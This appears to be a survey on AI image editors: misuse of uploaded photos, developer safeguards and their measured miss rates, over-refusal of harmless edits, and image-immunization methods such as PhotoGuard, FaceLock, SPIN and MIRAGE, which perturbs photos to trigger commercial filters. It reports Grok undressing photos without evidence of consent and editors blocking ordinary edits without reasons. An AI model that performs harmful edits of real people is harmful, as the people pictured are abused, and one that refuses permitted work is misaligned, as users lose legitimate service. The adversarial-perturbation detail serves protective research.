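The comparison doesn't show that the rivals can protect a person when the user says nothing about consent. They may have refused because the requests were sexual, regardless of what the reporters said about permission. To find out, a tester would have to send each photograph and request three times: once saying that the subject agreed, once saying that she did not, and once without mentioning consent. If the answers differed, users could change the result by lying. A system that refused all three versions because of their content would be safer for sexual edits of real people,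 since an abuser has no reason to be honest about consent.

A reporter at The Verge tested Grok with photographs of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok readily removed his clothing in the free app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, which did not require an account. No one was wronged, since the uploader was the person pictured, but Grok made the edits without any evidence of that.

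### What developers say about photographs of adults

OpenAI has treated uploads as a separate source of risk since it launched image editing in ChatGPT. Its March 2025 addendum listed the ability to transform an existing image among the capabilities that posed new risks compared with DALL·E. OpenAI nevertheless lets users edit photographs of adults, relying on the checks before and after generation described in the first section.

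The September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives some idea of how well those checks work. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. With the more precise of the two new models, 77.0 percent of the prompts produced a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent produced a prohibited picture that a user would have seen.

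In the sexual category, the safeguards blocked 89.1 percent of prompts and missed 0.52 percent, which is consistent with one miss in a set of 193. The previous version, Images 2.0, missed 2.07 percent, which would be four prompts in a set of that size. OpenAI does not claim that the difference is statistically significant.

These failure rates are far below the 18 percent of harmful instructions that GPT Image allowed in EditSafetyBench, but OpenAI counted only prohibited pictures, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any picture. The models and prompts also differed. A large share of the results in OpenAI's test were harmless, which suggests that allow rates alone can greatly overstate the danger.

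OpenAI's figures are less informative about real people in uploaded photographs. The card doesn't separate edits from images generated from text alone. It groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and other rare problems, and the system missed 1.64 percent in that mixed category. The card includes no test of whether a subject had agreed. It counts a picture as "harmless" if it breaks no content rule, and the pilot with a glass of whisky could easily qualify. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a card for Images 2.6, so the September results already describe an older model.

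Google also lets users upload one picture for editing or several to combine into a new one, according to its *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*. For Nano Banana Pro, its more advanced image model, Google DeepMind lists filtered training data, content safety evaluations, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model produce output it shouldn't. These measures apply to generation as much as to editing.

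A newer Google feature makes it easier to use photographs of other people. It lets Nano Banana 2 draw on a user's photo library to make images of people close to them, as heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2* reports. The user first has to give Google access to the library, but the other people who appear in it, such as a sister or an old flatmate, have not given their permission.

xAI's main public commitment is the January limit on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. As worded, it applies only to the public Grok account, which is consistent with what The Verge found. It also concerns only clothing, so it would not cover a false bruise or a false arrest.

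Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX editors, treats abuse through text prompts and abuse of uploaded images as separate risks in its documentation. This is sensible, because a model trained not to produce a nude from a description might still produce one from a photograph. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight FLUX.2 [dev] without an additional filter. It refused none of their harmful requests, although any safety training it had received might still have made some of the pictures less explicit.

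### What they say about photographs of children

The rules for children are stricter, but they mostly address sexual material. OpenAI's 2025 rule against editing uploaded photographs of children was broader, because it also covered harmless edits. In the September 2026 card, OpenAI neither repeats nor withdraws that rule. It says only that it runs several sets of evaluations for the higher-risk categories involving minors.

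OpenAI checks uploads for child sexual abuse material using two methods described in its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn looks for material that nobody has catalogued yet. In November 2026 OpenAI released its own detection tool, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It also published a model card for the image classifier (OpenAI, 2026).

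These tools can detect an uploaded photograph that is already abusive. An innocent class picture from a school website would pass both checks, so the system has to recognise an attempt to turn it into abuse material from the instruction or the result. A classifier trained on abuse images could help with the result, but by then the model has made the picture, even if the user never sees it.

Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes those developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law. This seems reasonable for a company that knows its customers, but a small developer may be much less able than OpenAI to detect abuse.

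Google's clearest age limit bars users under 18 from editing images in Gemini. If the limit works, it could stop some pupils from editing photographs of other pupils, but it doesn't protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads. Google DeepMind also includes child safety in its evaluations of Nano Banana Pro. xAI's terms prohibit sexual images of children, but a lawsuit like the one it filed in July comes only after an image has been made.

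### Checks that combine the photograph and the instruction

The obvious remedy for a filter that depends on wording is to check the photograph and the instruction together and predict what the edit would produce. Such a check could detect the pilot's uniform, for example. It could also allow requests to blur a bloody scene, which Gemini and GPT Image sometimes blocked.

OpenAI's combined analysis of uploads and prompts is meant to do this, though the company doesn't report how much it adds to the other layers. Hou and colleagues tested a similar idea on an open version of Qwen-Image-Edit. Before editing begins, they ask the editor's built-in vision-language model to predict from the photograph and the request whether the edited image will be safe, appropriate and legal. The model can reuse its earlier processing of the inputs, so the check adds very little time and needs no second model.

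Instructions placed inside the image can weaken refusals, because most safeguards were designed for typed text. Hou and colleagues therefore used harmful requests of this kind in their main test. Without the check, the open model carried out all of them. With the check, it still carried out 66.9 percent, and the share ranged from 8 to 100 percent depending on the kind of harm. This is a real improvement for one added question, and it made the model slightly stricter than GPT Image 1.5, which carried out about 70 percent.

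Another weakness of many filters is that they learn one fixed set of rules. Piao and colleagues addressed this with SafeGuard-VL, a model that takes an image and a written policy and decides whether the image complies. They first trained it to describe unsafe details that ordinary models tend to leave out. Then they used reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the correct label under the given policy.

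To test such filters, the researchers used Nano Banana to turn unsafe pictures into safe ones with small changes, such as replacing a weapon with a camera. They then labelled the pairs under five policies. The share of pictures labelled unsafe ranged from zero under the most permissive policy to 59 percent under the strictest, which prohibits even a kiss.

A filter of this kind could be useful for editing because companies and countries have different rules, as the treatment of bikinis in EU law and in X's rules shows. But SafeGuard-VL classifies a single image without considering the editing instruction. If its policy prohibited pictures of real people in swimwear, it would block a holiday photograph of someone in a swimsuit that a user only wanted to brighten. It would also need the source photograph to detect whether the edit added the swimwear.

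Even a filter that worked out exactly what an edit would do to a photograph would not know whether the subject had agreed.

### What strict rules cost

Because a system usually can't check consent, it has to allow or refuse whole kinds of edit. The cost of refusing depends on how many of the people who ask for an edit are abusing someone. Suppose a share *q* of requests of one kind go against the subject's wishes. A system that refuses them all turns away

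$$\frac{1 - q}{q}$$

harmless requests for each abusive one. If half of the requests to undress a person in a photograph were abusive, the system would refuse one harmless request for each abusive one. If one in 10,000 requests to change a background were abusive, it would refuse 9,999. These shares are invented, but the real ones probably differ at least as much. The harm from a fake nude is also much greater than the inconvenience to an adult who wanted one of himself. A complete refusal to undress real people is therefore easy to defend, and a refusal to change backgrounds is not.

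Editing systems seem to refuse few harmless edits of ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues tried their six harmless instructions on 200 everyday pictures from MagicBrush, an image-editing research dataset. Gemini blocked 3.6 percent of the requests and GPT Image 0.7 percent. The paper compares these rates with over-refusal scores of 14.0 and 11.5, but those scores include edits of unsafe images. For safe images alone, the paper's first table gives 10.9 and 7.0 percent. A harmless request was therefore about three times as likely to fail with Gemini, and ten times as likely with GPT Image, when the picture came close to a sensitive theme.

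On a large service, even a low rate of mistaken refusals can block many harmless edits. If a quarter of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images were edits, and its current model still blocked 0.7 percent of harmless ones, about 7 million harmless edits would fail each week. Both assumptions are illustrative.

Refusals affect some users more than others. GPT Image must have blocked at least 17 of the 180 harmless requests, or 9 percent, on safe images in the sexual category. People who sell swimwear, teach life drawing or document their recovery from breast surgery are more likely than other users to have such pictures. In a forum post titled *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, someone in the lingerie trade complains that the model began rejecting ordinary product pictures after months of useful results.

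Another user complains in *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn* that Gemini blocked colour correction and background changes on a personal photograph without giving a reason. Single complaints like these don't show how common the problem is, but missing explanations also turned up in the tests of Qwen and Grok. An honest user who gets no reason can't tell whether to change the request, try again later or give up. A detailed reason would help that user, but it would also help an abuser find wording that gets past the block. A company could reasonably name the rule involved without revealing what triggered it.

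OpenAI could refuse all photographs of real people, much as its *Sora 2* system card describes for uploads to the video model at launch. But this would remove much of the reason to use a photo editor. OpenAI advertises Images 2.5 as better at placing familiar subjects from reference photographs in new settings, and says the most meaningful images draw on real people, places and memories. Many of those pictures show friends and relatives who would be happy with the result but have never told OpenAI so.

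## How protective perturbations work

Image immunization means altering a photograph slightly before posting it, so that an AI editor will fail or refuse to edit it. Viewers should notice no difference. The hospital in the earlier example could immunize the nurse's picture before putting it on its website.

An invisible watermark carries information about a picture's origin that a detector can read, but it doesn't interfere with editing. Glaze and other style cloaks for artists interfere with a model's training, whereas immunization protects a single picture from a model that has already been trained. Some researchers also use "immunizing a model" to mean changing its weights so that it can't produce certain content. The model's developer would do this, while anyone with a suitable program can immunize a photograph. These tools overlap in practice. *DCT-Shield* (2025), a paper on one immunization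 method, notes that people also use AdvDM and MIST, which were designed to prevent the copying of art, against malicious edits.

### Small changes that add up

A digital colour photograph stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 to 255. An adversarial perturbation is a set of small changes to these numbers, chosen to make a neural network produce a wrong output. The perturbation budget caps each change. With a budget of 16/255, a value of 120 may move anywhere between 104 and 136. A value of 250 may fall to 234 but can rise only to 255, the top of the scale. If δ is the perturbation and ε the budget, the rule is

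$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where the left side means the largest change to any single value. The rule doesn't limit how many values change, so a perturbation can use all 786,432 numbers in a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels.

Changes too faint to see can have a large effect on an encoder's output if they all push it in the same direction. Suppose that one number in the output is a weighted sum of 10,000 colour values, half with a weight of 0.01 and half with a weight of −0.01. Raising every positively weighted value by 16 and lowering every negatively weighted one by 16 increases the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 16 = 1,600. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically shifts by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 16 = 16. The two altered pictures look equally noisy, but the first shift is a hundred times larger. Real encoders are more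 complicated than a weighted sum, but random noise protects pictures poorly for the same reason.

To find the right directions, a program uses the gradient, which lists how much some measure of the output would change if each colour value rose a little. Developers use gradients in training to adjust a model's weights. For immunization the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the photograph, in a procedure called projected gradient descent:

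1. Run the model on the photograph and calculate a loss, a number that gets lower as the output gets closer to the failure the protector wants.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every colour value.
3. Move every value by one small step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Bring any value that has gone beyond the budget back to the limit.
5. Repeat with the altered photograph.

As a formula, each round replaces δ with

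$$\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big)$$

With a step of 2/255, a value of 120 that should fall goes to 118, then 116, and reaches the limit of 104 after eight rounds. Further rounds still help because the best direction for one value can reverse once the others have changed.

Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights, so a protector can design a perturbation directly against an open-weight editor. For a closed commercial editor, the protector has to hope that a perturbation made for another model will also work. Nasery and colleagues found that existing methods did not protect photographs from closed commercial editors.

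### PhotoGuard and its two attacks

Immunization is older than diffusion editors. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) describes early versions that worked against editors based on generative adversarial networks, the previous generation of image models. Later work on diffusion editors builds on PhotoGuard, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues introduced in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). PhotoGuard has two forms, which the researchers call attacks because the person protecting the photograph is attacking the editor.

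The encoder attack aims at the VAE encoder *E*. It looks for a perturbation that brings the latent of the photograph *x* as close as possible to the latent of an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey square:

$$\delta_{\text{encoder}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{grey}}\|_2^2$$

A person still sees the photograph, but the diffusion model receives something close to the latent of a grey square. The model therefore has little of the original to preserve, but it can still follow the text. In one example, Salman and colleagues tried to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. The result still showed two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws.

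The diffusion attack aims at the finished picture instead. If *f* is the whole editing process, the attack solves

$$\delta_{\text{diffusion}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{grey}}\|_2^2$$

so that the editor's output itself resembles the grey square. In the wedding example, the suits disappeared as well. The price is a much heavier calculation, because the program has to trace the effect of each colour value through every round of denoising. This exceeded the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so the researchers traced it through only a few rounds.

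They tested both attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255 and 200 steps. For 60 edits, they compared the edit of the immunized photograph with the edit of the original. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{r}$$

Here *r* is the typical difference between the two pictures, measured in brightness levels, so a lower PSNR means a bigger difference. They also used SSIM, which compares local structure and equals 1 for identical pictures.

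| Added to the photograph | PSNR | Typical difference *r* | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 19.21 | 28 levels | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 14.91 | 46 levels | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 13.58 | 53 levels | 0.50 |

The row for random noise is a control, showing that even an ineffective change to the photograph alters the edit somewhat. The researchers looked for starting noise that produced a realistic edit of the original and reused it for the immunized copy. This favored the protector, because an attacker who gets a bad result can try again with different noise. The edits also used masks or descriptions of the whole picture, so the results provide little evidence about instruction-driven editing.

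Salman and colleagues did not expect perturbations alone to provide lasting protection, because a photograph can stay online for decades and a perturbation made for current models may not work on later ones. They therefore want developers to offer a service that immunizes pictures against the developers' own models. Developers would also build a backdoor into each new model so that perturbations already in circulation still make it fail. Policymakers would have to encourage or even compel companies to do this.

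An advantage of this plan is that the developer would cooperate with the person adding the perturbations. In other uses of perturbations, the two are opponents, and the developer can defeat the perturbations by training a better model. Under this plan, though, the developer would be doing extra work mainly for people who are not its customers, and someone who downloads an open-weight model could try to train the backdoor out.

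### Unknown instructions and unknown masks

The owner of a photograph can't know what a stranger will ask an editor to do with it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *EditShield*, addressed this problem for instruction-driven editors. Their method relies on the fact that InstructPix2Pix encodes the photograph separately from the text, so the photograph's latent is the same for every instruction. EditShield pushes that latent as far as it can from its original position:

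$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[\|E(f(x+\delta)) - E(x)\|_2^2\big] - \beta\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

In this formula, *f* is a small random change to the picture, such as a blur, a slight rotation or a crop. Averaging over many such changes makes the perturbation less likely to fail when the picture is altered. The last term keeps the perturbation faint.

Chen and colleagues used a budget of only 4/255, which lets a pixel value of 120 move between 116 and 124. They protected 2,000 pictures from InstructPix2Pix's own dataset and 1,000 from MagicBrush, then edited them with two versions of InstructPix2Pix. When the instruction was to turn a picture of a girl into a cartoon, the edit replaced her with a group of cartoon characters. Fifty people rated a small sample of 20 edited pictures and judged that most did not meet the request. The protection worked best when the instruction added or replaced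 an object.

EditShield resembles PhotoGuard's encoder attack in that neither depends on the text prompt. The main differences are that EditShield uses no target picture and is designed to withstand blurring and cropping.

In inpainting, the attacker also chooses a mask. Someone who wants to put a celebrity in a fake arrest can keep only the face and have the model generate the rest, which discards any perturbation outside the face. In *DiffusionGuard*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) randomly vary the outline of the mask while computing the perturbation, so that it doesn't depend on one shape. They also noticed that inpainting models produce a detailed face in the first round of denoising, whereas ordinary diffusion models begin with rough outlines. They therefore target only that round, by making the network's first noise prediction as large as possible, which takes much less computation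 than tracing the whole process.

Their benchmark has 42 images, mostly celebrity portraits, each with five masks and ten text prompts, for a total of 2,100 edits. The table gives one of their measures, which uses the CLIP model to score how well the change in the picture matches the prompt. Lower scores mean better protection.

| Mask the attacker uses | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | DiffusionGuard |
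|---|---|---|---|
| The one used to compute the protection | 24.40 | 21.17 | 18.95 |
| Four others | 24.29 | 23.30 | 21.84 |

With an unfamiliar mask, PhotoGuard lost more than two thirds of its effect. DiffusionGuard, by Choi and colleagues, lost more than half, so it reduced the problem but did not solve it. It also needed 11 seconds of computation to match what PhotoGuard achieved in about 90. Instruction-driven editing needs no mask, so Choi and colleagues' work on masks matters mostly for products that also offer inpainting.

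### Letting the edit succeed on the wrong face

*Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that no single perturbation is likely to stop every possible instruction. Its method, FaceLock, therefore aims to make the person in the edited image unrecognisable rather than to prevent the edit.

An obvious way to do this is to compute a perturbation that defeats a face-recognition model and then give the altered photograph to the editor. This hardly works, because the editor removes most of the perturbation as it redraws the picture. In one example, Wang and colleagues asked for a police uniform and scored how similar the face was before and after the edit. The score was 0.972 without protection and 0.901 with this simple kind. They then included the editor's encoder *E* and decoder *D* in the calculation, which lowered the score to 0.273. The man in the picture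 still looked like himself to a human viewer, however. The final version therefore also measures differences in general visual features:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; d_{\text{face}}\big(D(E(x+\delta)),\,x\big) + \lambda\, d_{\text{features}}\big(D(E(x+\delta)),\,x\big)$$

Each *d* is a distance between the decoded picture and the original, and λ sets the relative weight of these distances. The calculation skips denoising, which saves time. In the example, the score fell to 0.093 and the face visibly changed.

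The main test used 2,000 celebrity portraits, 25 instructions and InstructPix2Pix. The table shows the average face similarity after editing, so a lower score is better for the person pictured.

| What the instruction changes | No protection | PhotoGuard | EditShield | FaceLock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing or accessories | 0.758 | 0.507 | 0.489 | 0.245 |
| Facial features | 0.849 | 0.483 | 0.673 | 0.339 |
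| Background | 0.896 | 0.837 | 0.770 | 0.362 |

The last row matters most for edits that put a real person in false circumstances. PhotoGuard barely reduced the likeness when only the background changed, so an edit that moved the nurse from a party to the ward would probably still have shown her face. FaceLock's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers optimised it against the same kind of face-recognition model they used to score it.

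They also found that raising the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the average similarity from 0.557 to 0.196, but the perturbation became visible at 0.05. They chose 0.02, which gave an average similarity of 0.314.

Changing the face protects a person only partly, since friends might still recognise the nurse from her tattoo or her ward. When the researchers asked for sunglasses on an elderly man, the result was a young woman in sunglasses, so the method carries the same risk to strangers as the invented faces described earlier. FaceLock also handles only portraits of one person, and Wang and colleagues describe group pictures as an open challenge.

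### Protection without a new calculation for each photograph

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for every picture. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) timed PhotoGuard in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*. Its encoder attack took 8 seconds per picture on a graphics processor and more than 5 minutes on an ordinary processor. The diffusion attack took 3.5 minutes and 45 minutes respectively and used 31 gigabytes of graphics memory, so few people would run it on every holiday picture.

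DiffVax (listed as an ICLR 2026 paper in the 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good*) avoids the repeated calculation by training a separate network to produce the perturbations. Once trained, the network can immunize a new photograph in a single pass. Lee and colleagues object that this approach still needs a graphics processor to run at a practical speed.

Their own method computes a single universal perturbation that people can add to any picture almost instantly on any device. They trained it on 10,000 captioned pictures from the web, using an unrelated target such as a tiger or the footballer Ronaldo. The training makes the model's attention layers, which match parts of a picture to words, respond to every photograph as if it showed the target. It also weakens their response to what the photograph really shows. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion to edit a protected picture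 of a bus, it returned an unrelated human figure.

A perturbation that has to suit every picture worked surprisingly well in these tests, although it should be weaker because it can't exploit the details of any one picture. The researchers computed it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 10/255 and then tried it on InstructPix2Pix with real photographs. Edits of the protected photographs had a PSNR of 13.82 when measured against edits of the unprotected ones, and a lower score means the protection changed the edits more. PhotoGuard's two attacks scored 14.33 and 14.99, despite a larger budget of 16/255. However, InstructPix2Pix is built on Stable Diffusion, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

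An attacker who works out a shared pattern could subtract it from everyone's photographs. Lee and colleagues reply that their method can produce many different patterns, even for the same target. A website could therefore give different users different patterns. These patterns still do not protect a photograph from every kind of tool, and *Adversarial Attacks for Good* lists separate defences against face swapping and against turning pictures into video.

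### What counts as success

PSNR and SSIM only measure how much two edits differ. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can mislead. When an editing model was told to "make her a witch", its edit of the unprotected photograph gave the woman heavy make-up. After two kinds of immunization, the edits had features such as a pointed hat instead. Neither immunization protected her, because both edits still made her a witch, but the PSNR values of 14.50 for one and 21.32 for the other would suggest that the first protected her much better.

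In an example from Wang and colleagues, the instruction was to add a hat, and the measures ranked two defences the wrong way round. The defence that blocked the edit scored 16.44, while the one that let the editor add a green hat scored 11.60, and a lower score is supposed to mean better protection. The failed defence scored better only because the hat in the unprotected edit was a different colour. CLIP scores can also miss a change of identity. When the instruction was to turn someone's hair pink, the score rose from 0.091 to 0.118 as the pictures got pinker, even though the person's identity had completely changed in the highest-scoring one.

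Protecting a photograph can defeat an edit by making the result ugly, by making the editor ignore the instruction, or by making the person unrecognisable. The table shows that these outcomes need not occur together, using the example of a request to add sunglasses to a portrait of a woman. The first row is modelled on the FaceLock result with the elderly man, and the last on a test by Dong and colleagues in which an editor asked to make a woman look like a zombie returned a picture of a hallway. The other two rows are invented.

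| Result | Ugly? | Instruction ignored? | Person unrecognisable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean picture of a stranger in sunglasses | No | No | Yes |
| The woman in sunglasses, covered in coloured noise | Yes | No | No |
| A clean picture of the woman without sunglasses | No | Yes | No |
| An empty hallway | No | Yes | Yes |

The outcome that protects the woman depends on what the attacker wants. Faked evidence of a crime has to be believable, so obvious noise in the picture would ruin it. An attacker who wants to humiliate her with a fake nude may be satisfied with a flawed picture as long as classmates or colleagues can recognise her. For that kind of abuse, recognisability seems the most important test, but most immunization research doesn't measure it.

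Dong and colleagues propose a measure called the immunization success rate. Two AI models assess each edit using the original photograph, the instruction and the edited result. The edit counts as blocked only if both models classify it as failing to follow the instruction or too damaged to use. This measure would correctly count both witches as failures of protection, but it would also count the stranger in sunglasses as one, although the woman might be happy with that result.

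Three people judged 150 of the edits to check the measure. They agreed with one another in 76 percent of cases and with the AI models in 74 percent. The models were therefore about as reliable as a person, but neither was very reliable, since two judges who each declared success at random 70 percent of the time would agree in 58 percent of cases.

### SPIN and instructions it has not met

Many methods compute a perturbation using a sample instruction, and the perturbation may work less well with other instructions. When Dong and colleagues tested their method, SIFM, on an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3, its success rate fell from 79 percent with the original instruction to 65 percent with new ones.

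Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, published a method in October 2026 that aims to hold across instructions. It begins with a full edit of the unprotected photograph and keeps the final latent as a reference. It then starts an edit of the altered photograph, stops after an early step and adds different random noise to make four versions of the unfinished picture. Completing all four edits would be slow, so SPIN predicts each result in one jump. In a flow-matching model, the predicted result is

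$$\tilde{z}_0 = z_t - t\,v$$

where $z_t$ is the unfinished latent, *v* is the network's estimate of the direction of travel and *t* is the share of the way still to go. The method then adjusts the photograph to make the four predictions as different as possible from the reference $z_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\tilde{z}_0^{(k)}, z_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

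The reasoning is that a perturbation disrupting several versions of one edit is less likely to depend on the details of a single instruction.

Gu and colleagues tested SPIN on 500 pictures with a budget of 8/255. They edited each picture with the instruction used to compute the perturbation and with five new ones, which makes 3,000 combinations. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 3, same instruction | Stable Diffusion 3, new instructions | InstructPix2Pix, same instruction | InstructPix2Pix, new instructions |
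|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 58 | 67 | 83 | 82 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 66 | 64 | 83 | 81 |
| EditShield | 60 | 50 | 77 | 79 |
| SIFM | 82 | 69 | 91 | 85 |
| SPIN | 90 | 85 | 94 | 91 |

SPIN has the highest rate in every column, and its lead on Stable Diffusion 3 grows when the instructions are new. It took 16 seconds per picture on a high-end consumer graphics card. The one-jump prediction seems to account for most of its effectiveness. On Stable Diffusion 3, using four versions of the unfinished picture instead of one lowered PSNR for new instructions only from 14.57 to 13.95, and using eight did not consistently improve the result.

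Among the older methods in the table, PhotoGuard's diffusion attack beat its encoder attack in only one column, although *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) describes the diffusion attack as the stronger and more computationally demanding of the two. EditShield's designers had found it better than PhotoGuard on InstructPix2Pix, but in the table it did worse than both PhotoGuard attacks on that editor.

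These percentages probably overstate what the perturbations achieve, because editors sometimes fail without any perturbation and the comparison has no row for unprotected photographs. If an editor failed on 40 percent of requests with unprotected photographs, a perturbation that did nothing would have a success rate of 40 percent. Such failures may have affected the results for PhotoGuard's encoder attack, which doesn't use an instruction. Its success rate on Stable Diffusion 3 was still nine points higher with the new instructions, perhaps because they were harder for the editor to carry out.

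Rates from different papers are not comparable either. With new instructions on InstructPix2Pix, PhotoGuard's encoder attack scored 82 percent in this test and 51 percent in Dong and colleagues' test, which used different pictures and different AI judges. Three researchers worked on both papers, so the group that designed SPIN also helped design the measure on which SPIN does best.

The 500 pictures include landscapes, artworks and indoor scenes as well as portraits, and Gu and colleagues report no face-recognition scores. SPIN altered the subject's appearance in one portrait they show, but an edit can fail by their measure and still show a recognisable person. They don't say how often that happened.

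## Whether protected photographs stay protected

SPIN's designers had access to the weights of the editors they tested. A stranger is more likely to use ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, whose weights are secret. Protection therefore depends on transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed against one model also has to work against another.

### Transfer to the commercial editors

In June 2026, Nasery and colleagues tested how well older methods transfer. They used 100 pictures from an image-editing benchmark, each with its own instruction, and 48 photographs of people, each with a request to place the person in an office. They computed the perturbations on a small open-weight FLUX editor with a budget of 16/255, then sent the protected pictures to GPT Image 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each service refused or failed to edit properly.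 MIRAGE is the researchers' own method.

| Method | GPT Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| BlurGuard | 9.5 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| TDAE | 14.2 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| MIRAGE | 100.0 | 88.5 | 94.0 |

BlurGuard and TDAE did little better than PhotoGuard, although both were designed to transfer. Even these low figures probably overstate how well the older methods protect photographs. An AI judge counted an edit as failed if it didn't follow the instruction, which sometimes happens without any perturbation, and the comparison has no row for unprotected pictures to show how often.

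Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, found the same weakness. They protected pictures against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gave them to five other editors, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen-Image. All five edited the protected pictures about as well as unprotected ones, though the paper supports this with example pictures instead of success rates.

When a protective perturbation fails to transfer to a generative editor, the editor tends to erase it, because it redraws the picture. Any other tool can then edit the output. An image classifier that the perturbation fails to fool leaves the picture unchanged, with the perturbation still in it.

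### Setting off the service's own filter

MIRAGE targets the safety filter that checks uploads rather than the image generator. Nasery and colleagues alter a harmless photograph so that this filter wrongly flags it, which they call false moderation. The refusal doesn't depend on the editing instruction, so the owner doesn't have to guess what a stranger will ask for.

The filters are secret too, but they all do a similar job, and open models that recognise the same kinds of content can stand in for them. The researchers used eight. Most of these turn a picture or a text into an embedding, as face-recognition models do with faces. The method adjusts the photograph until its embeddings point in nearly the same direction as those of forbidden material:

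$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{8} \phi_i(x+\delta), \qquad \phi_i(x+\delta) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{y \in T} \cos\big(F_i(x+\delta),\, F_i(y)\big)$$

Here $F_i$ is one of the open models, and *T* is a small set of forbidden examples, in this case five images and three texts with sexually explicit content. The score $\phi_i$ is the average similarity between the altered photograph and those examples. One of the eight models is a moderation filter, and for that one the method raises the "unsafe" score instead.

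Sexual examples worked better than violent ones, which fits the earlier finding that editing services react most reliably to nudity. At the full budget, Gemini refused all the photographs of people when the examples were sexual, but only 27 percent when they were violent.

The method also has to deal with large photographs. The open models accept only small pictures, often 224 pixels wide, so a program must shrink the photograph before they can process it. A perturbation computed only on the shrunken copy is too coarse to protect the full-size file. Nasery and colleagues therefore also cut 16 random patches from the photograph at full resolution and add the scores of the eight patches most similar to the forbidden examples:

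$$\phi_i(x_{\text{whole}}) + \frac{0.25}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \phi_i(x_j)$$

If the whole picture scored 0.30 and the eight patches averaged 0.40, the total would be 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.40. The patches mattered most for Grok. At a budget of 8/255, Grok refused 17 percent of the photographs of people when the method used only the whole picture and 75 percent when it also used patches.

The next table shows the percentage of refusals on those 48 photographs at each budget. It comes from a slightly different run, so the figure for Grok at 8/255 is not quite the same.

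| Service | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image | 7 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| Gemini | 0 | 17 | 75 | 100 |
| Grok | 5 | 23 | 77 | 100 |

At the full budget, all three services refused all 48 photographs of people, so the misses in the main test presumably came from the other 100 pictures. This is encouraging for the people immunization is meant to protect, though a sample this small can't rule out a true failure rate of around 6 percent.

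The results may not last. Nasery and colleagues reran all their experiments on 10 June because providers can change their filters without notice, and they saw MIRAGE's success against Grok fluctuate significantly between early and mid-June. OpenAI has since released newer models, and *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), a benchmark of image editors, lists two versions of GPT-Image-2.5. An owner who protected a picture in June could find out whether the protection still worked in December only by uploading the picture to each service.

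### Ordinary handling and deliberate removal

A posted photograph undergoes a lot of processing even if nobody tries to attack it. MIRAGE withstood most of this processing well. Compression, shrinking to half size and a simulated screenshot did not reduce refusals. The most damaging routine treatment, which imitated how a social network prepares a preview picture, still left 73 percent of the photographs protected on GPT Image, 77 percent on Gemini and 75 percent on Grok.

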